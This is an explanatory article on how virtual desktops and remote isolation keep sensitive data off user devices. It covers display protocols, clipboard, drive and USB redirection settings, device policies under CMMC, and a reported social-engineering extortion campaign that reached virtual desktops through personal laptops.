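# Virtual desktops and remote isolation for keeping sensitive data off user devices

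## How a remote desktop keeps files off the user's device

A remote desktop is a computer that someone uses from a distance. The programs run on a server, and the files stay on storage near it. The user's device (the endpoint) receives a constantly refreshed picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. In virtual desktop infrastructure (VDI), central servers run many users' desktops this way. This leaves administrators with fewer copies of the software to update. It also improves security, because nobody can copy a file from a laptop if the file was never stored there. That appeals to anyone guarding patient records or unreleased designs, and it makes VDI one candidate for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

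The idea is older than the personal computer. Mainframe users worked at terminals that did little or no computing, and graphical terminals for Unix systems followed from about 1984. An Oracle executive coined the term "thin client" in 1993. It now means a simple device built to display a remote session, with little or no local storage or software. In 1995 Citrix repackaged Windows NT as a system that several people could use at once, and Microsoft later licensed the technology back for Windows NT 4.0.

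### One session from login to logout

Microsoft documents the connection sequence for Azure Virtual Desktop, its cloud service, in enough detail to trace one user's connection. Suppose an analyst working from home wants to open a spreadsheet of customer accounts.

1. She signs in. Microsoft's identity service checks who she is and returns a token, which her client program trades for a digitally signed list of the desktops and applications she may use.
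2. She picks a desktop. The client opens an encrypted connection to a gateway, the server that admits connections from outside.
3. The gateway checks the request and passes it to the broker, which assigns her to a session host. This is the server or virtual machine on which her programs will run and her spreadsheet will open.
4. The broker alerts the session host over a channel that the host itself opened when it started up. The host then makes its own outbound connection to the same gateway.
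5. The gateway relays traffic between the two sides. Inside that relay, the client and the session host set up a second layer of encryption between themselves, and the picture starts to flow.

Because the host connects out to the gateway in the fourth step, it needs no open port for incoming remote desktop connections, unlike the host in a traditional installation in a company's own server room. According to Microsoft's *RDP Shortpath for Azure Virtual Desktop*, a session always begins through the gateway, but the client and host can then switch to a faster direct path. On a private network, that path does require the host to listen for connections.

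Citrix has the same roles under other names. StoreFront handles sign-in and the list of desktops, and a Delivery Controller contains the broker. The client then receives a small connection file and connects to the session host without going back through those management servers. For users outside the company firewall, a gateway at the network's edge secures the connection.

What happens to a user's files at logout depends on whether the organization chose persistent or non-persistent desktops. A persistent desktop keeps the user's files and settings between sessions, but it requires more storage, more backups and separate updates for each desktop, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Using virtual desktop at-home and in-office (ITSAP.70.111)*. A non-persistent desktop is a copy of a shared master. The system discards that copy when the session ends so that the next user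 gets a clean one, according to a 2016 guide to telework security from NIST, the US standards agency. On a non-persistent desktop, our analyst's spreadsheet has to be saved on a separate file server, or she will lose her work.

### What crosses the network and what stays behind

A display protocol sets the rules for sending screen images to the user's device and input back to the session host. Microsoft's is the Remote Desktop Protocol, or RDP. The session host draws the whole desktop image and sends only the parts that have changed. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements* gives typical figures for one ordinary monitor under the default settings: 100 to 150 kilobits per second while someone works in Word, 7.5 to 8.5 megabits per second for full-screen video, and almost nothing when the screen is still. At the Word rate, an hour's work produces about 45 to 70 megabytes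 of image data. Most keystrokes and clicks sent to the host take less than 100 bytes each.

Before sending a frame, the host sorts its contents into video, still images and text, and compresses each differently. On average about 80% of the graphics data is text, according to Microsoft's *Graphics encoding over the Remote Desktop Protocol*. The host sends this text as images of letters, so the endpoint doesn't receive the underlying characters.

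The spreadsheet stays on the server. If it has 400,000 rows and the analyst's window shows forty, her laptop receives only the pixels for those forty. The formulas she has not clicked on, the hidden columns, the edit history and any passwords the program uses to query a database remain on the session host.

Two features can put sensitive data on the user's device. Microsoft's *1.3 Overview* of the graphics commands notes that the protocol allows the client to keep a persistent bitmap cache. This means fragments of past screens can remain on the device after the session ends. The second feature, multimedia redirection, sends the original video stream to the device to be decoded. Microsoft recommends it wherever possible because it makes video smoother. This is harmless for most offices, but an organization that needs to protect recordings, such as witness interviews, would be sending them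 to the device.

### Pictures, text and files

A full virtual desktop is only one kind of remote session, and several tools that feel similar to use send quite different data to the user's device.

| Form | Where the program runs | What reaches the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full virtual desktop | Virtual machine or shared server | Picture of a whole desktop |
| Published application | Server | Picture of one program's window |
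| Remote browser isolation | Browser on a server | Rendered web pages |
| Remote physical workstation | The user's own office PC | Picture of that PC's screen |
| Terminal | Server | The characters that commands print |
| Remote code editor | Editor window on the endpoint, files on the server | The text of each file the user opens |
| Ordinary VPN | Endpoint | The files themselves |

A published application suits people who need a single program, such as a claims system, and gives them less to misuse than a whole desktop. Remote browser isolation means running a web browser on a server and sending the user only its rendered output. Organizations use it either to protect the user's device from hostile websites or to protect an internal website's data from the user's device. Some products send pixels, while others send drawing instructions or a rebuilt copy of the page. A rebuilt copy puts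 real text on the user's device.

NIST advises reserving remote access to physical office PCs for exceptional cases, although it looks like the cheapest option because the PCs already exist. The organization has to secure every PC that can be reached from outside nearly as well as a server, instead of concentrating its defenses on one gateway. The firewall also cannot inspect the contents of the encrypted connection. Citrix sells a version that manages office PCs through the same central system as its virtual desktops, which addresses part of the problem, but each PC still has to be secured.

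The tools in the lower half of the table matter most to programmers. With a remote code editor, a helper program on the server typically reads the files, and the editor window on the laptop fetches the text of whichever file the user opens. A terminal session over SSH, the standard encrypted way to type commands on another machine, sends the laptop whatever text the commands print. In both cases, the laptop holds an exact copy of the text it displays. The same SSH connection can usually transfer whole files too, unless an administrator has disabled this. NIST notes that encrypted tunnels, including SSH tunnels, protect data on its way to the device but not after it arrives.

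Copying files in bulk is slower when a remote desktop sends only images of the screen. Ten million characters of source code come to about 10 megabytes as text, which a home connection can transfer in a few seconds. At perhaps 5,000 characters to a screen, the same code fills 2,000 screens, and anyone who captured them would still have to turn the images back into text without errors. An organization can impose this limit by running the editor and the terminal inside the hosted desktop, so that only their images leave it. Programmers often dislike this setup because each keystroke has to make a round trip before the letter appears.

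### Redirection, and what "data never leaves the data center" means

A completely isolated remote session would be awkward to use, so vendors provide redirection, which links a local clipboard, drive, USB device or printer to the session. Microsoft describes two settings for this in older versions of Windows Server, one that the administrator sets on the host and one that the user ticks in the client program. NIST observes that most remote desktop systems let users copy files to their own devices so that they can work on documents locally.

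Microsoft's bandwidth guide gives the example of a user who works on plain text for most of a session, using hardly any bandwidth, and then prints a 200-page document on a printer at home. All 200 pages cross the network to the client, even though nothing has malfunctioned and no attacker is involved.

A remote desktop keeps all files in the data center only in a display-only session, where every redirection is off and only images (and perhaps sound) reach the endpoint. The common sales claim that data never leaves the data center is still too broad for such a session, because information shown on the screen, such as a table of people's salaries, is exposed outside the data center. The settings that close each path vary by product. Closing them all also stops people from taking out legitimate results. The usual solutions are an output review, in which people or software check a file before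 it may leave, and an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given time.

### Four ways to lose the data

A remote desktop protects data very well when a laptop is lost. NIST tells organizations to assume that a hostile finder will either search the device for data or use it to get into the network. If the session was display-only, the finder will recover little beyond cached screen fragments and whatever the operating system wrote to disk when it was short of memory. For this reason, the British government's *BYOD Guidance* ("bring your own device"), since withdrawn, recommended showing staff a "presentation" of information on personal devices. Keeping files off the laptop doesn't prevent a finder from logging in, so organizations also need strong authentication, preferably with a second factor.

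Malware on the user's device is much harder to defend against, because it can read the screen, record the keyboard and take control of the session. *Security architecture anti-patterns*, a 2019 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that malware can hijack a remote desktop session even when the user logged in with two factors, much as criminals hijack online banking sessions. The warning is about administrators who manage an important system from a less trusted device, which the paper calls "browsing up", but it also applies to an analyst who opens sensitive files from a family computer. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* likewise says that controls inside the session can add protection, but the security of the device where it starts always limits how secure the session can be.

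A remote desktop still limits what malware on the user's device can steal. On an ordinary laptop, malware can copy every document on the disk at once. With a display-only session, it has to watch or control the session, and it can reach only what that user may open. It also leaves traces on servers that the organization controls, which are useful if somebody reads the logs. For sensitive work, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends devices that the organization owns and can lock down, usually called managed devices. This suggests that the security of the user's device still matters with VDI.

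Careless users mostly leak data by making convenient copies, such as saving a file to the desktop to work on during a flight or putting it on a USB stick that later goes missing. A display-only session prevents both, which is probably how it stops the most everyday leaks. Users can still attach the wrong file to an email inside the hosted desktop if the session host can reach the internet, so the host's outbound connections need limits too. The session also can't stop a stranger from reading the screen over a user's shoulder. Administrators can be careless too, and the Canadian Centre lists misconfigured software as one of the most common risks of VDI.

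A malicious insider has a valid login and permission to view the data, so a remote desktop mainly slows exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. The insider can no longer easily copy a whole database in an afternoon, but can still easily read it and take notes or photograph the monitor with a phone. How much the delay helps depends on the secret. A file of several terabytes is almost useless in fragments, whereas a chemical formula or a merger price fits on one screen and can be memorized. Insiders who administer the system are a separate risk because they can turn redirection back on.

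### Between an ordinary laptop and an air gap

An ordinary work laptop, even with an encrypted disk and a VPN, stores files and exposes them to other software running on it. At the other extreme, an air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. Remote attackers therefore have no connection to exploit, but users generally have to go to where the system is.

A remote desktop can't have that last protection, because users must be able to reach it from elsewhere. It also concentrates many users' access in a few servers. Microsoft's *Privileged access* lists VDI among the intermediaries that attackers target to steal stored credentials and get into the corporate network. A flaw in the gateway can expose every desktop behind it.

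How well a remote desktop keeps files off the user's device depends mostly on how the organization sets it up. If the session can use a personal laptop's clipboard and local drives, it is only a little safer than a VPN. A display-only session on a locked-down thin client in a guarded office comes fairly close to an air gap in preventing files from being carried out through the endpoint, though an intruder who breaks in through the gateway would not need the endpoint.

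## Deciding what to host and which devices may connect

Hosting everything is expensive and slows down people whose work isn't sensitive, but hosting only the obviously sensitive files usually leaves copies of them on laptops and in email. It is easier to sort the data before choosing the devices, because the data determines how much risk from a device the organization can accept.

### Sorting the data

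1. List the data. Each team names what it would least like a competitor or a criminal to have, and who decides who may use it. The list should describe contents ("customers' addresses and payment history") rather than machines ("the sales server"), because contents move between machines.
2. Find every copy. The usual places are backups, spreadsheet exports, email attachments, test systems filled with real records, and suppliers' computers.
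3. Sort the data by size and by how much harm one screenful would do. Size largely determines how long it would take to steal the whole thing through the screen. To judge the harm, imagine a photograph of the worst screen, not a typical one, in hostile hands.
4. Choose the session form. This should be the narrowest one in which people can still do their jobs.

Finding the copies usually takes the most work. ND-ISAC's *The Role of VDI for CMMC* (2025), a paper from a group of US defense companies that share security information, gives some reasons copies spread. Companies send documents to suppliers and subcontractors whose computers they don't control. Engineers often need to download or print blueprints, and when their own devices aren't approved for this, the files end up in other channels. Moving the master copy to a server doesn't remove these copies. The organization has to delete them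 or move them into the hosted environment, and give people a way to do the work that created them.

A remote session is most useful for protecting a large asset when any single screen of it would be harmless if leaked. The sizes in these four examples are invented but realistic.

| Asset | Size | Screens needed to show it all | Harm from the worst screen | Session form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database, 2 million records | 2 gigabytes | 50,000, at 40 records each | Moderate | Published application |
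| Source code, 10 million characters | 10 megabytes | 2,000 | Usually low, sometimes severe | Hosted desktop with the editor inside it |
| Design document, 30 pages | 5 megabytes | About 30 | Severe | Display-only session for a few named readers |
| Very large binary file | 2 terabytes | About a billion | Almost none | Terminal or job queue on a server next to the file |

Most people who use a customer database look up one customer at a time. A published application can show them one record per search, which raises the number of screens needed to view every record from 50,000 to 2 million. Someone who opened a record every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need almost two years to see them all. The application can also cap lookups, since a clerk who handles sixty customers a day has no reason to open six thousand records. A full desktop with a database query tool would remove most of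 this protection, because one query could put every record into a single file within minutes. The most worrying copy is often the test database, which developers fill with real customer records because realistic data is hard to invent.

Source code is harder to keep off user devices because programmers' tools copy it by design. Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, normally gives each programmer the whole project and its history. A company with eighty programmers may therefore have eighty copies on laptops, plus more on build servers and perhaps with the provider of an AI coding assistant. Outsiders could do little with ordinary business software, so it may be reasonable to leave that code on managed laptops and host only the valuable parts. Passwords and access keys should be kept in a separate store instead of in the code, because a single screen of code can expose them.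 Programmers who work inside a hosted desktop still need to bring in outside libraries and send out finished software, so the server needs controls on what it may upload.

Hosting protects the design document least. Someone can copy all of it in thirty photographs, and an engineer who reads it carefully can remember the main idea. The remote session still prevents someone from forwarding the file to the wrong supplier and records who opened it, but most of the protection has to come from keeping the number of readers small and choosing where they read it. The list of copies should include email attachments, printouts and recordings of meetings where someone presented the document.

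The very large binary file, at two terabytes, might be raw data from a seismic survey or a set of AI model weights. A monitor can show perhaps 2,000 bytes of it at a time, so displaying the whole file at one screen per second would take about 32 years. Nobody needs to read it that way, because programs process it and people look at the results. The server's internet connection is far more dangerous than the display, since an unrestricted line of one gigabit per second could send out the whole file in about four and a half hours. The results need their own entry on the list, because a geologist's finished map fits on one screen and may be worth more than the recordings behind it.

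### What malware can do on each kind of device

Malware that fully controls a thin client can watch and take over a session just as it can on a family laptop. The devices differ in how easily malware gains that control and how soon anyone notices. According to older British government advice, *BYOD guidance device security considerations*, giving up management of a device increases an organization's risk mostly by creating more opportunities for attackers. With sensible precautions, a compromise does about as much damage on an unmanaged device as on a managed one.

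| Device | How an attacker could get control | What malware could see or do in a live session | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin client | A flaw in its software, or its management server | Everything, but getting there is hard | The organization |
| Managed laptop | A malicious file, or a support tool that the organization allows | Everything the user can see and do | The organization's security software |
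| Personal laptop | Any program that the owner or a relative installs | Everything the user can see and do | Often nobody |
| Phone | A malicious app with powerful permissions, or costly spyware | Often little without those permissions, everything with spyware | Often nobody |

A thin client is the safest of these mainly because its user can't install anything. Many models also restore a clean copy of their software at each restart, which removes most malware. However, the hosted desktop is an ordinary Windows or Linux machine, so malware can infect it and run there without being on the thin client.

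On a managed laptop, the organization can block unapproved programs, install updates and search for signs of an intrusion. The owner of a personal laptop is usually its administrator, so an attacker who tricks the owner can take over the machine. The organization may not find out, and if data is stolen, it may have no right to examine the laptop for evidence.

Phones are harder to classify. Their operating systems isolate apps from each other, so a malicious app normally cannot read a remote desktop window in another app. But Android users can grant an app permission to record the screen, or to use accessibility features that read the screen and press buttons. Criminals who steal from banking apps often trick people into granting these permissions. Small screens and awkward typing limit what people do on a phone, and therefore what can leak. But many employees also approve their logins on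 the same phone, so whoever controls it may have both the session and the second factor.

### What the rules require

The most exact rule on endpoints comes from US defense contracting. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program sets three levels of security for contractors. Levels 2 and 3 protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret government information. A company that handles CUI must meet 110 security requirements, which apply to every laptop that stores, processes or transmits it. The cost of compliance can therefore depend heavily on whether a laptop that only displays a virtual desktop counts as doing so.

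Section 170.19 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations puts such a laptop out of scope if its settings allow no CUI to reach it "beyond the Keyboard/Video/Mouse sent to the VDI client". The same test applies at all three levels, although Level 1 covers federal contract information, a less sensitive category. At Levels 2 and 3, the company must be ready to justify why the device can't handle CUI.

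The conditions are stricter than this wording suggests. The Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the department also known as the Department of Defense, lists what a company must do to keep an unmanaged device out of scope:

- Block copy and paste, file transfers, screenshots and printing to the device.
- Turn off local drives and any feature that caches data on the device, and do so on the server.
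- Require a second login factor that is separate from the device, such as a hardware token.
- Admit only authorized users, and only from allowed locations.

Enforcing the limits on the server matters because the owner of a personal laptop can change the client program's settings. The ban on caching presumably covers the screen fragments that some remote desktop clients save. A phone used to view the session shouldn't also generate its login code. Virtru's *What the May 2026 CMMC FAQ Means for Contractors Handling CUI*, a vendor's summary of a later edition, describes the same limits on drives, printing, copying, screenshots and file transfers.

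A contractor would be unwise to rely only on a written policy that forbids staff to use the clipboard, though some companies would prefer this to turning it off. The regulation uses the term Contractor Risk Managed Assets for devices that could handle CUI but aren't supposed to under company policy. At Level 2, assessors mostly review the paperwork for these devices and make limited checks, but at Level 3 they treat them as devices that hold CUI. The Department of War is less lenient about virtual desktops. If the settings allow CUI to reach the endpoint, the endpoint is a CUI asset and fully in scope.

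On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the phase of its certification program that would have expanded third-party assessments from November 10, and it ordered a 60-day review, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Contractors must still assess themselves against the same NIST requirements, and the government will conduct some assessments itself, according to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*. By September 9 the department had received more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The endpoint test still matters during the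 suspension because a company has to decide which devices are in scope before it can assess itself.

General advice leaves more to judgment. NIST's current telework guide is still Souppaya and Scarfone's (2016) *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)*. A later NIST bulletin based on it, which PubKGroup summarizes, suggests tiers of remote access. For example, an organization might let its own laptops reach most systems, personal laptops a few, and personal phones only email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2013) similarly advises that personal devices may be acceptable for non-sensitive data, but that sensitive data calls for devices from a set list.

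Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes virtual desktops among its approaches to personal devices, according to Duo's *5 actions to comply with NCSC new BYOD rules*. The NCSC also warns that no configuration makes personal devices safe for everything an organization does. If an organization has given administrator access to users of personal devices, an NCSC researcher quoted in UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds security warning over use of BYOD* tells it to "revoke that access immediately". This fits the sorting procedure, because misuse of an administrator's screen can do more harm than misuse of almost any other.

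### The UNC3753 campaign

In the first five months of 2026, an extortion group showed how an attacker can get into a virtual desktop through a personal laptop. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the campaign, which targeted dozens of US organizations in legal, financial and professional services, based on cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The paper calls the group UNC3753, but it is also known as Luna Moth, Chatty Spider or Silent Ransom Group. It has been active since at least March 2022.

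An attack often began with a short email about an invoice, with no link or attachment. Google's analysts think the email was meant to make the recipient worry about security. Someone then phoned, claiming to be from the company's IT helpdesk, and offered to fix a security problem or help move data to a new system. The caller asked the employee to share their screen through Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Quick Assist, a support tool built into Windows. Often the caller also wanted the employee to install a remote support program for longer-lasting access. One attacker held five Teams calls with the same person over three days.

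In some cases the employee was using a personal laptop. The attackers set up a Zoom session on it, then opened the employer's virtual desktop with the ordinary Windows 365 or Citrix client. On the employer's servers, this would have looked much like the employee starting work. The attackers looked through OneDrive folders and network drives. They searched the firms' document management systems for tax forms, audit files, client agreements and Social Security numbers, and gathered what they found into folders such as Downloads. They then sent the files out with file transfer programs, through personal cloud storage accounts or from the victim's email. Sometimes they persuaded the employee to send the files.

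In one incident, the group copied 1.7 gigabytes from an employee's local OneDrive folder to a Google Drive account. It then moved to a virtual desktop session and took another 14.4 gigabytes with WinSCP, a common file transfer program. Reams and colleagues do not say whether this incident began on a personal laptop.

The 14.4 gigabytes of files almost certainly went straight from the session host to a server that the attackers controlled. They can't have left as screen images, because ordinary office work produces at most about 70 megabytes of those an hour, and sending that much would have taken over 200 hours. If they did take that route, blocking outgoing file transfers from the host would probably have stopped the theft, but turning off the clipboard and local drives would have made no difference.

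Many of the attacks went from first contact to extortion within one business day, and in recent cases the group was searching for and stealing data in under an hour. The extortion email often arrived within 30 minutes of the attackers leaving. In it, they threatened to contact employees and clients and publish the files if the victim didn't respond within three days.

The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) adds that the group has consistently targeted US law firms since spring 2023. If a phone call fails, the group may send someone to the office who claims to need a backup of the computer and plugs in a storage device. The FBI attributes these visits to the group, while Mandiant's analysts consider the link likely but have too little forensic evidence to be certain. The attacks are hard to detect because the group uses the same tools as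 real IT departments, according to The Record's *FBI warns extortion hackers are visiting US law firms to steal data*.

The CMMC conditions keep files off a personal laptop but do little to control who operates it, so a laptop that met every condition could still have let these attackers in. The employee would have logged in with a hardware token from an allowed location, and the caller would then have taken over the mouse. Blocking screen capture might have hidden the session from the caller, but the caller could still have talked the employee through each step.

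### Admitting only company-owned devices

Mandiant recommends letting only company-owned devices log in to virtual desktops and VPNs. The sign-in service checks that the device is registered with the organization before allowing a connection. A caller who has taken over a home computer then can't open the desktop from it, even with the employee's password and login code. The organization can also see which remote support programs are running on the devices that connect.

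This would have closed the route through personal laptops but not stopped the whole campaign, because many companies allow Teams and Quick Assist on company laptops, and employees can share their screens from those just as easily. Mandiant therefore also recommends blocking unapproved remote support programs, and suggests considering limits on remote control in Zoom and Teams. It advises organizations to watch for large transfers out of virtual desktops and to set alerts for sudden bursts of searches and downloads. It recommends extra login checks for people who open virtual desktops from personal devices, so it evidently expects some organizations to keep allowing those devices.

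Lewis Brisbois, a law firm with more than 1,600 attorneys, expects to permanently ban access from personal devices after a wave of fake IT calls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lewis Brisbois Calls Remote Staff to Offices After Cyberattack* (2026). Its head of information security warned staff about the calls on June 5. Five days later, after blocking outside access to its internal networks, the firm told remote and hybrid employees to work from an office or take their office computers home.

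The calls resembled Silent Ransom Group's methods, although it's unclear who made them or whether anyone got into the network. The firm also didn't have enough computers to hand out. An administrator wrote that the arrangement would last until the firm could buy and distribute more equipment, and warned that office computers might have trouble with home Wi-Fi.

### The case for personal devices

One reason to allow personal devices is speed. An employer can give someone access to a virtual desktop in an afternoon, whereas ordering and shipping a laptop may take weeks. Microsoft's *How to have secure remote working with a BYOD policy* (2020) describes how organizations had to expand home working rapidly that year, some by relying on employees' own devices. Speed is a good reason to allow personal devices in an emergency, but a weaker reason to rely on them permanently, because an organization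 without spare computers has little to fall back on if it suddenly has to block personal devices, as Lewis Brisbois found.

Personal devices also save money. ND-ISAC describes the "swivel seat", where someone has one computer for protected work and another for everything else, each with its own accounts, and considers the extra hardware and licenses prohibitively expensive. The cost is real, especially for small suppliers, but easy to exaggerate. The company pays for each user's hosted desktop whichever device connects to it. Since the programs run on the server, a company-owned device can be a cheap thin client or a basic laptop. The saving from using personal devices is therefore closer to the cost of buying and maintaining a basic machine than an engineering workstation.

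Contractors are the strongest case for remote desktops. A manufacturer can't install its security software on the laptops of thirty suppliers, and a consultant with five clients won't want five computers. Contractors need the information anyway, and without a remote desktop they would probably get it as email attachments, which is clearly worse. ND-ISAC argues for this use but cautions that a virtual desktop doesn't replace security on the endpoint.

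Another company may manage a contractor's laptop well, in which case the host organization can ask for evidence and require good management in the contract. A freelancer's own laptop is a bigger risk. For longer projects, it may be simplest to send the freelancer a thin client.

The UNC3753 cases show that attackers can get into virtual desktops through personal laptops. Mandiant doesn't break down its cases by device, so we can't tell how much more often this happens than with company laptops. Still, the attackers needed no rare skill or unknown software flaw, and an employer has few ways to notice a stranger controlling a computer it can't inspect. Employers should generally require company-owned devices for sensitive data and base any exception on what the session can reach.

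In the four examples, a contractor with a personal laptop could reasonably use the customer lookup application if it shows one record at a time and caps lookups. Someone who took over that laptop for an hour would get a few hundred records at most. The same contractor shouldn't get a full desktop with access to the firm's document store, because an intruder could take everything the contractor can open within an hour. The design document should stay off personal laptops and phones entirely, because an intruder would need only a few minutes to read it. Access to the source code and the very large binary file should require a company-owned device, along with tight limits on what the servers can send out.

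## Closing the clipboard, drive, USB and printing paths

After an organization chooses which devices may connect, it has to decide what they may exchange with the session. Each redirection has its own setting, and most redirections exist because somebody needed them for work. In this table, "out" means from the session host to the user's device.

| Redirection | What it carries | Direction | What stops working when it is off |
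|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | Text, images, sometimes files | Both | Pasting between local and hosted programs |
| Local drives | Whole files | Both | Opening and saving local files in the session |
| Low-level USB | Raw traffic from a device | Both | Scanners and unusual equipment |
| Printers | Documents | Out | Printing at home or at a desk |
| Speakers | Sound | Out | Calls and training videos |
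| Microphone and webcam | Sound and video | In | Calls and video meetings |

### What the vendors turn off by default

Microsoft's Windows 365, which provides ready-made hosted desktops, now turns off the clipboard, drive, low-level USB and printer paths by default. Microsoft lists the change under the week of August 4, 2025, in *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex*. It applies only to new desktops and to older ones that an administrator reprovisions (rebuilds). A desktop from early 2025 that nobody has rebuilt probably still has all four paths open.

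Some shared desktops keep the old settings even after a rebuild if the administrator starts it from the wrong page of the management console, according to the Microsoft blog post *Enhanced security defaults for Windows 365 Cloud PCs* (Su, 2025). An organization's existing policies also override the new defaults, so if an old policy allows the clipboard for a group of desktops, a new desktop that joins the group will soon allow it too.

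Azure Virtual Desktop, where customers configure more themselves, got the same four defaults in 2025. They apply only to new host pools, which are groups of session hosts that share settings. Microsoft didn't change existing pools but recommended turning off any redirection they don't need, according to Su's *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* (2025).

Citrix still allows the clipboard by default. An older version also connected the user's local drives automatically at login, according to Citrix's *File Redirection policy settings*. Checking a live desktop is safer than trusting the documentation, because one Microsoft page still lists the Windows 365 clipboard as on.

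Some customers had trouble reopening the clipboard. In a comment under Su's post, one administrator reported that pasting had failed intermittently since mid-August, even with the recommended override, and that Microsoft support had reproduced the fault. This matters for security because people who can't paste often email things to themselves instead.

### Why the session host should enforce the settings

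Redirection in Microsoft's protocol uses virtual channels, which are extra streams of data inside the remote session. According to Microsoft, each channel needs a program on the session host and a matching module in the client. If an administrator turns off the clipboard channel on the host, the client has nothing to connect to, whatever client the laptop runs. If the channel is off only in the client, the laptop's owner may be able to turn it back on or install a different client that ignores the setting.

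Microsoft's *Configure client device redirection settings for Windows App* warns that client settings are no substitute for correct settings on the session host. Client settings are still useful as a second layer in case someone misconfigures the host, and for applying stricter rules to particular devices, such as personal phones. When client and host settings conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

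Azure Virtual Desktop administrators can control these settings centrally on the session host or the host pool, but Microsoft's accounts of how the two interact conflict. According to its clipboard documentation, the most restrictive setting takes effect, so a clipboard that is off on the session host stays off even if the host pool allows it. According to Su's announcement, the host pool's settings override policies set on the session host. Turning redirection off in both places avoids the problem.

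Horizon is a virtual desktop product that Omnissa took over from VMware. According to VMware's documentation, a central group policy that turns off drive redirection overrides both the local settings and Horizon's own more flexible policies.

### The clipboard

The clipboard is the hardest redirection to give up. Without it, a support worker has to retype an order number from a local chat window, and an engineer can't copy an error message into a search engine on her laptop. But few people need to copy everything in both directions, so partial clipboard access is often enough.

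Microsoft has separate settings for copying out of the session and copying into it. Each can block the clipboard completely or allow one of these:

- plain text
- plain text and images
- plain text, images and rich text, which keeps formatting
- all of these plus HTML, the format of web pages

The administrator applies these settings to the session hosts and restarts them. The host pool must also allow the clipboard, or copying won't work at all. Citrix's *Clipboard format control* describes a list of permitted formats for each direction. According to VMware, Horizon administrators can allow copying into the virtual desktop, out of it or both ways, or block it.

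For most sensitive work, the best compromise is to let people paste plain text, such as a web address or a command, into the session but copy nothing out. The Center for Internet Security, which publishes recommended configurations, advises blocking copying out of the session on more sensitive systems because people rarely need it, according to Tenable's *CIS Microsoft Windows 11 Enterprise v4.0.0 L2.audit*. Engineers probably need it more often, but usually only for a line or two, which they can retype.

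Allowing only plain text out still lets sensitive data leave, because customer lists, passwords and source code are all plain text, and ordinary software can encode any other file as text. A size limit helps only if it is very small. Horizon allows up to 65,535 kilobytes in one copy, about 64 megabytes, and VMware recommends at most 16 megabytes for performance. Under either limit, someone could copy the ten million characters of source code from the earlier example all at once. With a limit of 5,000 characters, about one screenful, they would have to copy and paste 2,000 times.

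Horizon applies the lower of the client's and server's size limits, so a user can't raise the limit from the laptop. Citrix's *Clipboard Redirection* describes a size limit for each copy into a session on a Mac host, and a cap on the clipboard's bandwidth. With a cap of 8 kilobits per second, the same source code would take almost three hours to copy.

When clipboard redirection is off, users can still copy between programs inside the session, as Citrix confirms for Linux session hosts. A newer Citrix setting lets users copy from one hosted session to another without the data reaching the local clipboard. By default, it also blocks copying from the user's device into the session. Moving the chat program or the ticket system into the hosted environment may therefore remove most of the need for an exception.

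These limits don't record what people copy. Horizon's clipboard audit and Citrix's Session Recording can log clipboard use, but an administrator has to set them up. Microsoft recommends data loss prevention software, which inspects what users copy or send and can block it.

### Local drives

Drive redirection is the easiest way to move files in bulk. According to Microsoft, the session host presents the laptop's disks to hosted programs as if they were the host's own, and passes each file read or write to the laptop. A user can drag a folder of 10,000 files between the session and the laptop. An infected program in the session can also reach the laptop's files, and an infected file on the laptop can get into the session.

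Drive redirection covers internal disks, USB sticks and any network drives the laptop uses, according to Microsoft's *Configure fixed, removable, and network drive redirection over the Remote Desktop Protocol*. Microsoft offers one-way redirection for the clipboard but doesn't appear to offer it for drives.

Drive redirection should be off in sensitive sessions. Microsoft says that turning it off by central policy in its products also blocks copying files through the clipboard, though text and images still pass. Staff then need another way to bring files in, such as an upload folder with malware scanning, and an output review for anything that has to leave.

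Phones and cameras are easy to miss because a phone plugged into a laptop usually connects as a media player, not a disk, and Azure Virtual Desktop has a separate setting for redirecting media players. This redirection is on by default in host pools, according to Microsoft's *Configure Media Transfer Protocol and Picture Transfer Protocol redirection on Windows*, although a setting on the session host can still block it. It isn't one of the four redirections that Microsoft turned off in 2025.

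### USB devices

A remote session can use a USB device in two ways. In high-level redirection, the laptop operates the device and sends only its function, such as a webcam's picture, to the session. In low-level redirection, the laptop sends the raw USB traffic, and the session host operates the device as if it were plugged in there. According to Su, the 2025 defaults turn off only the low-level method, so mice, keyboards and webcams still work.

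The low-level method is riskier because it gives the session the whole device, including any storage inside it. Blocking it mostly affects people with scanners or unusual equipment, such as laboratory instruments. Microsoft's *Configure USB redirection on Windows over the Remote Desktop Protocol* describes the method's practical limits. It works only from a Windows device, and the user can't use the equipment locally at the same time. It also needs a network delay under 20 milliseconds to work reliably, so it may not work well for people at home.

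Azure Virtual Desktop can allow a single approved device, even restricting it to one USB port, or a whole class such as imaging equipment. Approving a single device is safer, since approving a class allows every camera and scanner. But USB devices report their own identity, so an approved list is better at preventing accidents than at stopping a determined insider whose device reports a false one. It may be simpler to connect a single laboratory instrument to a computer inside the protected network.

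### Sound and webcams

Microphones and webcams send data into the session, so they are a poor way to steal files from it. Speakers send sound out, which is harmless for most data because it isn't audio. Software could encode a file as sound, but the transfer would be slow. The risk is greater when the session contains sensitive recordings, such as witness interviews. An organization could turn sound off for staff who handle these recordings, or have staff listen in a supervised room.

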